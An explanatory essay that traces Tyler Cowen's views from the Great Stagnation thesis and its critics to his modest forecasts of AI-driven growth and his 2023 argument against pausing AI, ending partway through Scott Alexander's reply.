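# Tyler Cowen from The Great Stagnation to AI optimism and opposition to a pause

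## The Great Stagnation: why Cowen thought growth had slowed

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and chairman of its Mercatus Center. He has written the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok since 2003. In 2023 he published an essay against halting AI development, and he has been one of the best-known opponents of a pause ever since. *The Great Stagnation* (Cowen, 2011) had argued that American living standards were growing slowly because the country had used up its easy sources of growth. Anyone who believes that has a reason to think it would be a serious loss to delay a technology that might supply new ones.

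The book rests on median income, the income of the family or household in the middle of the distribution. If the richest tenth of families double their income and nobody else gets a raise, average income jumps and the median stays where it was. The other measure that matters here is total factor productivity. Economists take the growth of output, subtract what extra capital and extra labour would account for, and treat the remainder as a rough gauge of technological progress:

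growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of national income, about a third. If output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1.5 percent, the remainder is 3 − 1 − 1, or 1 percent. Because it is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management and any errors in measuring output.

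Much of the dispute over Cowen's book was about its title. Cowen used "stagnation" to mean slower growth, not zero growth. The economist David Henderson objected on the website Econlib that to stagnate is to stop, and Cowen replied in the comments that he was following established usage. He also suggested comparing what shoppers gained between the catalogues of 1917 and 1957 with what they gained between those of 1957 and 1997. The later catalogue is better in both cases, but Cowen thought the improvement was plainly bigger in the first forty years.

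### Fruit that a country can pick only once

Cowen called the easy sources of growth low-hanging fruit, and he named three kinds. One was free land. Through the end of the nineteenth century, American settlers could get good land for very little, but it could be settled only once.

Technology was another. Between about 1880 and 1940, inventors turned the science of the previous two centuries into electric light, cars, refrigeration, mass communications and modern sanitation. In *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*, a New York Times column that accompanied the book, Cowen (2011) compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in 1905 and saw most of these arrive. He was born in 1962 and had seen the personal computer and the smartphone, but otherwise mostly better versions of things that already existed, which change daily life less than the first versions did.

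The last kind of low-hanging fruit was clever children with little schooling. In 1900, according to figures from the book quoted in Henderson's review for the Cato Institute, 6.4 percent of Americans of the relevant age finished high school and 0.25 percent went to college. High-school graduation peaked at about 80 percent in the late 1960s, then fell to about 74 percent, while college enrolment among 18-to-24-year-olds reached 40 percent. Sending a gifted farm child to college yields a great deal, but by 2011, Cowen wrote, the student on the margin of going often could not write a clear sentence or do basic arithmetic.

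Schooling is the most convincing of these explanations, and two of Cowen's sharper critics, Henderson and Arnold Kling, largely accepted it. The timing also fits, since the graduation rate stopped rising just before growth slowed. Land explains the slowdown poorly, because the frontier had closed by about 1890, some eighty years before growth slowed. Henderson also pointed out that rents fell from between 6 and 8 percent of national income in the 1900s to 2.2 percent in 2009. One would not expect that decline if scarce land were holding the economy back.

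That leaves technology to explain most of the slowdown, and Cowen's evidence for this was mixed. He used a series by Jonathan Huebner, a Pentagon physicist, in which worldwide innovations per person peak in 1873. In *Systemic Slowdown*, the economist Yamamura attacked the series because the choice of what counts as an innovation is subjective. Henderson's more fundamental objection is that there is no good reason to divide by population, because everyone can use the same invention at once. Huebner's ratio fell by about 60 percent while world population quadrupled, so the number of innovations per year rose by 60 percent.

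Cowen had better support in the work of Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. Thousand Nations' *Innovation Shortfall, Low Hanging Fruit, and the Frontiers of Knowledge* (2011) reproduces the passage: Jones attributed 80 percent of American growth from 1950 to 1993 to ideas discovered earlier, together with heavy extra investment in education and research. The share of a country's people who do research can rise for a long time, but not forever.

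### The break of 1973, and a figure that needs correcting

Median income, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1973. It rose only 22 percent between 1973 and 2004, and then fell. Annual growth slowed from about 2.7 percent to a little over 0.6 percent between the two periods. At the slower rate, a family's income takes more than a century to double, rather than one generation. Most rich countries slowed at about the same time, so Cowen inferred that they shared a single cause, a technological plateau.

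In the book he wrote that at the earlier rate the median family would by then have had "over $90,000", and in the column he set that against a current figure of "around $50,000". Neither number is quite right. Fifty thousand dollars was roughly the median for households, which include people living alone, and families had more. The $90,000 belongs to a different calculation, as figures from the sociologist Lane Kenworthy make clear. The blog Asymptosis, in *It’s Not the Innovation, It’s the Distribution*, reprinted them. In 2007 dollars the median family had about $51,000 in 1973. Compounding that sum over the 34 years to 2007 gives:

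| Annual growth, 1973–2007 | Where the rate comes from | Median family income in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | what happened | $64,000 |
| 1.7% | growth of GDP per family after 1973 | about $90,000 |
| 2.7% | the median's own growth, 1947–73 | about $126,000 |

Cowen's $90,000 is what the median family would have earned if its income had kept pace with average output after 1973. If its income had kept growing at the earlier rate, the figure would be closer to $126,000, so Cowen understated the slowdown. Annual growth in median income fell by two percentage points. About half of that decline also appears in average output, and a shortage of new technology is a natural explanation for it. The other half comes from the median falling behind the average, which a shortage of new technology does not explain on its own.

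### The internet, and output that nobody tests

Cowen thought the internet was wonderful for curious people but generated little income, because so much of it was free and it took so few people to run. This was his answer to the obvious objection in 2011 that the internet had changed everything. The New York Times columnist David Brooks illustrated the point with job counts of about 2,000 at Facebook, 300 at Twitter and 17,000 at eBay. The think tank CEPR (2011) replied that Brooks had it backwards. The reply has some merit, because a product that pleases millions and needs hardly any workers is about as productive as possible.

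The value people get from free websites is part of consumer surplus, the difference between what they would pay for something and what they do pay. In Marginal Revolution's *Russ Roberts asks for a response on TGS, plus some all-purpose responses*, Cowen put the internet's unpriced surplus at about 2 percent of income, perhaps 3 or 4, and treated it as a one-time gain rather than an addition to growth every year. On a family income of $64,000, 4 percent is about $2,600. His estimate would have to be ten times too low for free websites to close even the smaller gap in the table.

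Henderson thought Cowen focused too much on how consumers use the internet and too little on how producers use it. Airlines, banks and shops use it to cut their costs, so people benefit whether or not they enjoy being online. That is fair, but these gains lower prices, so much of the benefit should show up in ordinary income statistics.

Cowen also argued that official figures make the economy look better than it is. When a family buys bread, the price is some evidence of what the bread is worth to them. Nobody buys a government department's work, so statisticians value it at what it costs. Health care and education do have prices, but insurers or the state pay many of the bills, and patients and students can't easily judge what they are getting. Steve Waldman gave the clearest account of this in Interfluidity's *On Tyler Cowen's "Great Stagnation"*, and added finance to the list. Waldman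 suggested that some of the money spent in these sectors is a transfer to the people who work in them, but GDP counts it as production.

This kind of error affects the growth rate because the sectors have grown as a share of GDP; a constant error would not. Suppose one of them makes up a tenth of GDP and delivers value worth half of what it costs. GDP is then overstated by 5 percent. If the sector expands to a fifth of GDP, the overstatement rises to 10 percent, and about five percentage points of the growth recorded in between did not happen. Cowen did not show that the true discount is close to half, and Waldman said that nobody has a way to estimate it.

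The book's advice was modest compared with its diagnosis. Cowen wanted Americans to give scientists higher social status, keep trying to improve education, and accept that slow growth might last a while, instead of making promises on taxes and spending that only fast growth could pay for. Henderson called the proposals tepid and asked why a supporter of free markets had not mentioned deregulation, starting with the Food and Drug Administration's control over new medicines.

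### What the critics made of it

Some early replies listed things that had improved. Kling, on Econlib (2011), recalled that a driver with a broken-down car in 1953 had no phone, credit card or cash machine, and that doctors routinely mistreated ulcers and high blood pressure. Cowen answered below the post that Kling was ignoring the most important evidence, the income statistics. That was a reasonable reply to the post, since lists of gadgets can't establish a rate of change and Cowen had never denied that there were gadgets.

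The income statistics have problems, though, which Cowen's colleague Russ Roberts (2011) described in *The Great Stagnation?*. Divorce rose steeply in the 1970s, and divorce can lower median household income even when nobody's pay changes. A couple earning $40,000 and $20,000 counts as one household with $60,000, but after they separate they count as two, with $40,000 and $20,000. Roberts added that official price indexes overstate inflation because they miss improvements in quality, and that surveys which follow the same people over time find most of them doing better than their parents.

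Cowen replied that household size made little difference, and that households were also shrinking in the 1960s, when median income was rising fast. Roberts countered that the number and type of new households mattered more than their size. Bryan Caplan, another colleague, took a position between theirs in Bet On It's *When Does Changing Household Size Resurrect American Economic Performance?*. He estimated that adjusting for family size adds about 20 percent to income growth between 1970 and 1990 and nothing between 1990 and 2010. Since the 1990s were a good decade even without the adjustment, that would leave one bad decade to support Cowen's argument instead of four.

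Two pieces of evidence suggest that this concession is too large. The Cato Institute's *US Median Household Income Has Risen More Than You Think* gives average household size as 3.28 people in 1967 and 2.54 in 2016. Dividing income by the square root of household size, as the Congressional Budget Office does because people who live together share costs, adds about 14 percent over those 49 years, or a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Dividing by the full number of people adds about half a point, but the slowdown is two points. In Marginal Revolution's *Does immigration account for relatively stagnant median income?*, Cowen also cited work by Ian Dew-Becker and Robert Gordon on hourly compensation, where the median stagnates too. Smaller households don't explain that, because a divorce does not change what either person earns in an hour.

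On prices, Roberts cited a study by Mark Bils, who found that official figures had understated quality growth in durable goods by almost 2 percent a year since 1988. Durables are only about a tenth of consumer spending, so correcting the error would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual real income growth. Cowen replied that the bias had probably been larger before 1973, so removing it would make the slowdown look worse. Roberts said he had no idea whether it had been larger. Even growth of 0.7 percent a year will let children in many families outearn their parents. The surveys are good evidence that living standards did not stand still, but Cowen did not think they had. The surveys would be evidence against a slowdown only if they showed gains as large as those of earlier generations.

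The most serious objection was to the logic of Cowen's argument. Henderson had asked for an explanation of weak growth in median income that also fit the healthier growth of GDP per head. Building on that request, a post on Econlib (2011) argued that if land, technology and schooling had run out, average output should have suffered along with the median. If only the median suffered, the Great Stagnation looked more like a "Great Redistribution", and the causes to examine were immigration, family structure and marriage patterns. A Newsday columnist made the related point that Germany and France were no more innovative than the United States, but income there had not shifted so sharply to the top.

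Cowen answered that he did not trust the averages, for the reasons given above about government and health spending, and he told Kling on Econlib (2011) that productivity figures do not show how the typical household is faring in any case. He also argued, in Marginal Revolution's *Median-itis and The Great Stagnation* (2011), that the total amount of innovation remained high but no longer had the same broad effects. His example was the Kindle, which was a real improvement for people who travel and read a lot but which the median American did not own. In a later interview, The New York Times' *Tyler Cowen on Inequality and What Really Ails America*, he said that if innovation matched the pace of 1890 to 1930, the middle class and the poor would gain so much that the income gap would hardly matter.

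This could be true, but it is an illustration, not a measurement. Henderson noted that Cowen had no aggregate data showing that the benefits of new inventions had narrowed.

The objection is also overstated. Growth in GDP per family did slow, from 2.6 to 1.7 percent a year, and redistribution explains only part of the one-point gap between that growth and the median's. Kenworthy's *Shared prosperity* finds that after taxes and transfers the median household had about 90 percent of average income until 1979 and about 80 percent by the 2010s. That decline cost the median household nearly $10,000 a year, but spread over four decades it comes to only about 0.3 points of growth a year. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what census figures and national accounts count. The Minneapolis Fed's *Where Has All the Income Gone?* concluded that census figures understate the median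 household's gains and national accounts overstate the average household's.

Brink Lindsey raised a different doubt in Reason's *Not So Stagnant*. GDP per head grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by 1.9 percent from then until 2007. But it had grown by only 1.3 percent from 1820 to 1870, 1.8 percent from 1870 to 1913 and 1.6 percent from 1913 to 1950. On this view, the postwar boom was the exception, and Cowen had mistaken a return to normal growth for stagnation. The figures seriously weaken the claim that Americans had enjoyed easy growth since the seventeenth century, but they do less to weaken the claim that something ended around 1973. Lindsey also pointed out that growth in output per hour had halved to 1.4 percent a year between 1973 and 1995, then recovered to 2.7 percent up to 2007. From 2007 to 2019 it was back to about 1.5 percent.

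### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Whether technology really had become harder to improve was something economists could test more directly, and the best-known attempt came nine years after the book. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (on whose earlier work Cowen had relied), John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* in 2020. They start from an identity:

growth from new ideas = research productivity × effective number of researchers

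The number of effective researchers is spending on research divided by the wage of highly educated workers. If ideas are as easy to find as ever, more researchers should bring faster growth. In the American economy as a whole, the number of effective researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has fallen. Research productivity is therefore down by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth per person constant.

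Because an economy-wide figure might hide a lot, they repeated the exercise in narrower settings. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew many times over while yields improved no faster than before. Lindsey had argued that when inventors exhaust one area, they find another, which a study of single products could miss. Data on whole firms, which can move into new products, partly address this objection, and research productivity fell in most of those firms too.

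This evidence strongly supports Cowen's mechanism but gives rather weak support for his date. Research productivity was already falling in the 1950s and 1960s, when incomes were growing quickly, so its decline can't by itself explain a break in 1973. The measure is total factor productivity, so it bears only on the half of the slowdown that median income shares with average income.

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University offered one reason why ideas might get harder to find. Newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier, which leaves them a shorter career once they get there. According to A Thousand Nations' summary of his findings, inventors produced their first invention at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and they were no more productive in old age to make up for the later start.

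Robert Gordon, also at Northwestern, made the same argument on a larger scale in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 could not be repeated, because a society can go from outhouses and candles to plumbing and electric light only once. He expected growth to stay slow, with an ageing population, weak schooling, inequality and public debt all holding it back.

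### The forecast

Unlike Gordon, Cowen expected growth to recover. The subtitle of *The Great Stagnation* ends with the promise that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better", and the last chapter gives three reasons: China and India were becoming customers for new inventions and would soon be making more of their own, the internet was bringing far more people into science, and Americans were starting to agree that their schools needed reform. About three weeks after publication, Cowen said on Roberts's podcast EconTalk, in the episode *Tyler Cowen on the Great Stagnation* (2011), that growth would improve once new areas of research began to produce results. When readers called him a pessimist, he protested that the plateau "won't last forever".

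Cowen did not say when growth would pick up again or which technology would cause it, so for years his forecast was almost impossible to prove wrong. But the forecast does follow from his argument, because if growth slowed when one set of great inventions ran its course, another set could revive it. By 2021 he was saying that this had begun.

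## Why Cowen came to think the stagnation was ending, and how much growth he expects from AI

Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which he worked on for about twenty years, explains why he cares so much whether growth recovers. In Cato Unbound (2019), the Cato Institute's online magazine, he summarised the book as a defence of sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. Rights get little space, but they rule out certain acts, such as killing innocent people to raise GDP. Within those limits, he argues, a society should seek the fastest growth it can sustain.

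Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have long disagreed about how to add up the gains and losses. Cowen avoids this problem by comparing societies that are far apart in wealth. Denmark today is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930 for practically everyone, so there are few losses to weigh against the gains. He argues that if a much richer society is better, so is the faster growth that leads to it. His measure of wealth includes leisure and a sustainable environment as well as GDP.

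Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in wealth if they last. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Cowen wrote, it would have ended up about as rich as Mexico. Such distant gains matter only if future people count as much as living ones, and Cowen thinks they do. He would discount money but not well-being. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today would be worth about 17,000 lives two centuries from now, which few people would accept.

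### Growth and catastrophe

The word "sustainable" in Cowen's growth rule is meant partly to address catastrophe. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, recorded in September 2018, Wiblin asked why Cowen wanted to raise the growth rate instead of making sure it never fell to zero. Cowen answered that his rule covered both. He said earlier drafts of the book had much more on existential risk, which he cut because other books now covered the subject, though he "never repudiated any of the ideas".

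Cowen did not say how to choose when growth and safety conflict. When the economist Eli Dourado asked him, Cowen (2019) answered in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* that better institutions usually improve both, and that the book had no solution for the remaining cases. He did say that extinction deserves special weight. He would refuse a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the value of the galaxy and a 49 percent chance of destroying it, although the expected value is positive.

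His argument therefore depends heavily on how long he thinks civilisation will last. If future people count fully and humanity could survive for millions of years, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than any amount of faster growth. Cowen accepts this but assumes a shorter future, according to notes on a talk in the Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*. He told Wiblin that he expected humanity to last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. He also conceded that maximising growth is no longer the right rule if civilisation might end quite soon. So the case for putting growth first works best if the future is neither very short nor very long.

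The interview also contains an early version of his opposition to a pause. Wiblin worried that technology was advancing faster than human wisdom. Cowen imagined a society of hobbits that would be safe from nuclear war, but said that creating it would take brutal totalitarian rule, which might cause such a war. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car," he said. He was talking about technology in general, more than four years before the open letter on AI.

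### A science of progress

In July 2019, Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published "We Need a New Science of Progress" in The Atlantic. They used "progress" to mean the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past two centuries. Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019) excerpts their main complaint, that progress is "understudied" and that the scholars who touch on it work in separate fields.

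They proposed a discipline called progress studies, which would examine the people, organisations, policies and cultures that had done well and then "attempt to concoct policies and prescriptions" for doing better (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?*, 2019). They wanted it to be "closer to medicine than biology" (quoted by Clifford in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*), meaning that it should try to solve problems as well as understand them.

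Many academics were indignant. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) wrote that critics pointed to the vast amount of research that already existed. Lady Science's *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds* was ruder and called the essay circular, because it seemed to promise that studying progress would produce more of it.

The critics were right that the subject was not new, since Robert Gordon and Charles Jones had been studying the causes of growth for decades without needing a new discipline. But Collison and Cowen had acknowledged the existing scholarship, and Coyle thought that many crucial questions about economic progress were still open. Collison and Cowen made a better argument when they said the new field should prescribe policy, because a historian of technology has little professional reason to tell a government how to run its laboratories. Their essay seems to have started a movement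 of writers more than an academic field. Collison's list of what followed it includes an online magazine, *Works in Progress*, and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy.

### The signs Cowen saw in 2020

About fifteen months after the essay, Cowen began to suggest that the slowdown might be ending. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Cracks in the Great Stagnation* (2020) dates one such remark to October 2020. In his November Marginal Revolution post *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020), he reposted a list that included the first working mRNA vaccine, a SpaceX launch, Apple's M1 chip and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He added cheap solar power and remote work, but concluded, "We are not there yet."

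A month later, in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), Cowen went further, writing that the stagnation was "almost certainly" over in the biomedical sciences, though less obviously elsewhere. His list of advances now also included DeepMind's work on protein folding, a malaria vaccine in late trials, a gene-editing cure for sickle-cell disease and better batteries. Many of the medical advances drew on new computing methods, including AI, so he expected more to follow. But he thought science was still too bureaucratic and specialised, and that people might become complacent again after the pandemic. At the end of the month, he wrote in a newspaper column, *The silver lining of 2020 was scientific advancement* (Cowen, 2020), that the year had brought more scientific progress than any in recent memory.

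Cowen presented all this as the recovery he had forecast. He wrote that *The Great Stagnation* was an optimistic book for anyone who read it to the end. He recalled saying several times around 2011 that the stagnation would be over within twenty years, and that the internet would end it once institutions had reorganised around it. The forecast he recalled is more definite than the book's general reasons for hope, and has a deadline of about 2031. It also fits what he told Wiblin in 2018, that growth comes in spurts and that the next one might come from the internet and AI. So he had not reversed his view, although vaccines and batteries were a rather different route from the one he had predicted, and he granted that events had not validated his specific scenario.

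Cowen's case in 2020, though, was mostly a list of improvements, which he had told Arnold Kling in 2011 was no answer to the income statistics. As a statistical test, he offered total factor productivity, which he thought might grow by 5 percent or more in 2021. According to Torenberg's *Escaping the Great Stagnation*, it grew by 3.2 percent in private business outside farming, the largest rise since 1983 but well short of the 5 percent Cowen had suggested. Cowen had also picked a bad year for the test, because output rises faster than measured inputs when half-empty shops and factories fill up again after a pandemic, even if nobody has invented anything.

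### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, suggested that AI would add half a percentage point to annual economic growth, which he called "very much a guess". His estimate was similar in June 2026, when New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) described a keynote in which he expected growth to rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

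Over twenty years the difference looks like this:

1.025²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰ = 1.639 ÷ 1.486 ≈ 1.10

Output ends up about 10 percent higher than it would have been. The gain is small compared with what AI companies predict but large by the standards of Cowen's own book, because an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make up most of the fall in GDP-per-head growth after 1973.

He expects no more than this because he thinks much of the economy will be slow to use AI. He said he could convince an AI researcher of this by having him sit in on a university Faculty Senate meeting. Economists call part of the problem cost disease, after work by William Baumol and William Bowen. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, so it tends to take a smaller share of spending, and industries that have not improved take a larger one. In the United States, these include government itself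 and much of health care and education, which the government subsidises.

A simple calculation shows how this holds growth down. Suppose AI adds two percentage points to annual productivity growth in a quarter of the economy and nothing elsewhere. The whole economy then grows 0.5 points faster. If falling prices shrink that part's share of the economy to a fifth, the same progress adds only 0.4 points.

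People and institutions also limit the gains in industries that do use AI. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines still depends on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves them. Elsewhere the obstacle may be staff who hate the software or a shortage of energy. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen argued that these obstacles become more limiting as AI gets stronger. He thinks that in some work the worst performer sets the level for the whole team, so a smarter AI adds little once the humans are the worst performers. This is the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

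Cowen's historical evidence is that electricity took up to forty years to spread and that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 percent. The steady growth rate is the stronger evidence, since cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived without moving growth far from that rate for long. But Cowen admits he can't explain why growth is so steady, and without an explanation it is hard to know whether AI would be an exception. His mechanisms are reasons to expect a small effect, but they would fit 0.2 percentage points or 1 point about as well as his estimate of 0.5.

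Cowen says he is as optimistic about the technology as the average person working on it, so none of this comes from doubts about AI itself. In March 2026 he released an online monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. Marginalism is the analysis of economic choices in terms of small changes, such as one more worker or one more loaf, and it has been central to economics since the 1870s. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) describes the last chapter as being about why marginalism will dwindle and what will replace it. Cowen seems to expect AI to change economics much faster than it changes GDP.

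### Weak links, and a forecast of 30 percent

Charles Jones, whose research on ideas Cowen relied on in 2011, has turned a similar intuition into a model. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, summer 2026), Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

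Jones built the model with his Stanford colleague Chris Tonetti, and Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises it. Output combines a large number of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. In symbols:

Y = [ ∫ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at a low value, 0.2. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved about 5 percent a year faster than people at the tasks they do, and that about 2 percent of tasks have passed from people to machines each year. If that means 2 percent of the tasks people still do, people will still be doing about half of today's human tasks in 35 years.

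Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so in Jones's estimate an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a gain of 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labour, which is about half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same figure if the output of half the tasks becomes unlimited while the output of the other half stays the same, since 2^(1/4) is 1.19. If the displaced workers could all move into the remaining tasks, output could roughly double, so the gain depends heavily on whether workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician.

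Jones's slides for a talk in May 2026 include two simulations of the model. The first continues the past pattern of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) reports that output in this simulation is 4 percent higher by 2040, and that any explosion in growth is visible only after 2100. Cowen's extra half point of annual growth would make output about 7 percent higher by 2040, so he is slightly more optimistic than Jones in the medium term. In the second simulation, machines improve at every task as fast as computer chips do, and growth is far faster.

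The two economists differ more about the long run. Cowen offers no mechanism that would push growth much beyond 2.5 percent. In Jones's model, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, so growth can eventually explode once machines do nearly all the weak-link tasks. Jones also thinks the dangers could arrive before the benefits, because a single broken link can ruin a chain even though strengthening one does little for it. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at programming could still help someone attack the financial system.

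Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post arguing directly against Jones, forecasts much faster growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because it expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work by around 2030. After that, slow human workers would no longer hold the economy back, and the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy.

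| Forecast | Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Jones, fastest case | 13% by 2040 | under 6 years |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% by 2040 | under 3 years |

Coey's criticisms of the model give the faster forecasts some support. The model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research. It has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and it takes its key values from decades in which nothing like current AI existed. These are good reasons to distrust the simulation that extends past trends, but they don't justify a forecast of 30 percent growth. Growth that fast would require robots to improve as quickly as software has, and the blog's main evidence is a graph of the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete. The blog's author simply assumes that the trend carries over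 to work such as rewiring a house or looking after a patient with dementia.

### The figures for late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). This is well above anything Cowen predicted, but it covers only three months, and growth was just 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent. According to *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (IANS, 2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had revised its price data.

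Part of the growth also came from building AI rather than benefiting from it. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent, while housebuilding fell as data centres squeezed it out. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one ever does useful work with it.

Output per hour is a better test. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The comparison with a year earlier, which is less noisy, shows a rise of 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, found that hourly output grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about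 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, with a similar pattern in total factor productivity (Syverson 2026).

That is an improvement of 0.7 points, a little more than Cowen expects from AI. But it began while AI investment was still tiny, so AI can't be the only cause, and the latest year was no faster than the average since 2022. Syverson also found that productivity had picked up most in the industries that use AI most, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. AI could still have a large effect later, because companies adopting a new technology spend years retraining staff and reorganising work, and the costs appear in the statistics long before the benefits. The pick-up would also have to outlast the boom that began in 1995, which faded after about a decade.

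These figures also leave out median income, on which Cowen based his argument in 2011. If the gains from AI go mostly to the people who own the computers, growth could return to its postwar rate while the typical family's income continued to rise slowly.

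## Does radical uncertainty favour going ahead with AI?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as humans on all tasks. Alignment means making AI systems pursue goals that match human values. Many people who want to halt AI fear that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to align it.

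Cowen (2023) gave his reasons for going ahead in a Marginal Revolution post of 27 March 2023, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He did not go through the arguments for existential risk, because he thought it was a mistake to answer them on their own terms. In outline, he argued:

1. Nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in stasis. Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and they saw no truly radical technological change.
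2. AI is bringing radical change back, and American dominance may be ending too.
3. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do in the long run, and nobody can foresee what AI will do.
4. Every specific AI future is therefore unlikely, including one in which AI kills everyone.
5. Stasis will end whatever Americans decide about AI.
6. So they can choose an upheaval that brings the benefits of AI, or an upheaval that may bring nothing.

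Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he did not claim that it would be painless. The printing press made the scientific revolution possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and helped cause Europe's wars of religion. He thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the printing press. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

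### The stagnation thesis as a premise

Cowen's first premise is a stronger version of his argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that living standards grew more slowly after 1973. In 2023 he described "an absence of truly radical technological change" over his whole life. He was born in 1962, so this claim also covers years when incomes were still rising fast. The two claims are compatible, since he had always said that the great inventions came before 1940, but the second is easier to dispute. The economist Noah Smith called the post very good but disagreed with this premise, because he thought radical change had been under way for more than a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out that he himself had gone from using rotary telephones to living mostly online.

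Cowen could concede most of this without much damage to his conclusion, which depends more on stasis ending than on how still things were before. The stagnation thesis mainly explains why he expects people to panic, since they have no practice living through what he calls "moving" history.

Events have supported Cowen's prediction that radical change was coming. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress by AI, has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher, but he expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

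Cowen expects AI to cause an upheaval on this scale but add only half a percentage point to annual growth. Both can be true, as in his example of the printing press, which transformed European religion and politics without making Europeans rich quickly. But half a point a year justifies less risk than the gains that AI companies promise would, so Cowen has to rely more on benefits that GDP leaves out, such as help with other existential risks.

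### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to Cowen's step from unpredictability to low risk. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he defined the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He couldn't tell what better argument Cowen might have in mind, so he considered three possibilities.

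Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions hardly ever threaten humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody knows how often such ships kill everyone, but that wouldn't reassure anyone. The estimated risk from AI depends on which past events one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed off humanity. But by Alexander's count, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and the new species wiped out the old one each time. The first record suggests a risk near 0 percent and the second a risk near 100 percent, and Cowen gave no reason to prefer the first.

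Alexander's second guess was that Cowen was counting possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders short of uranium or colonists bound for Venus. If someone can list a hundred such stories and only one ends in human extinction, the risk looks like 1 percent. The trouble is that the answer depends on how finely one divides the list:

| List of AI futures | Futures on the list | Futures in which AI kills everyone | Apparent risk |
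|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps, AI disappoints, AI kills everyone | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| The same list, with "AI helps" split into five versions | 7 | 1 | 14% |
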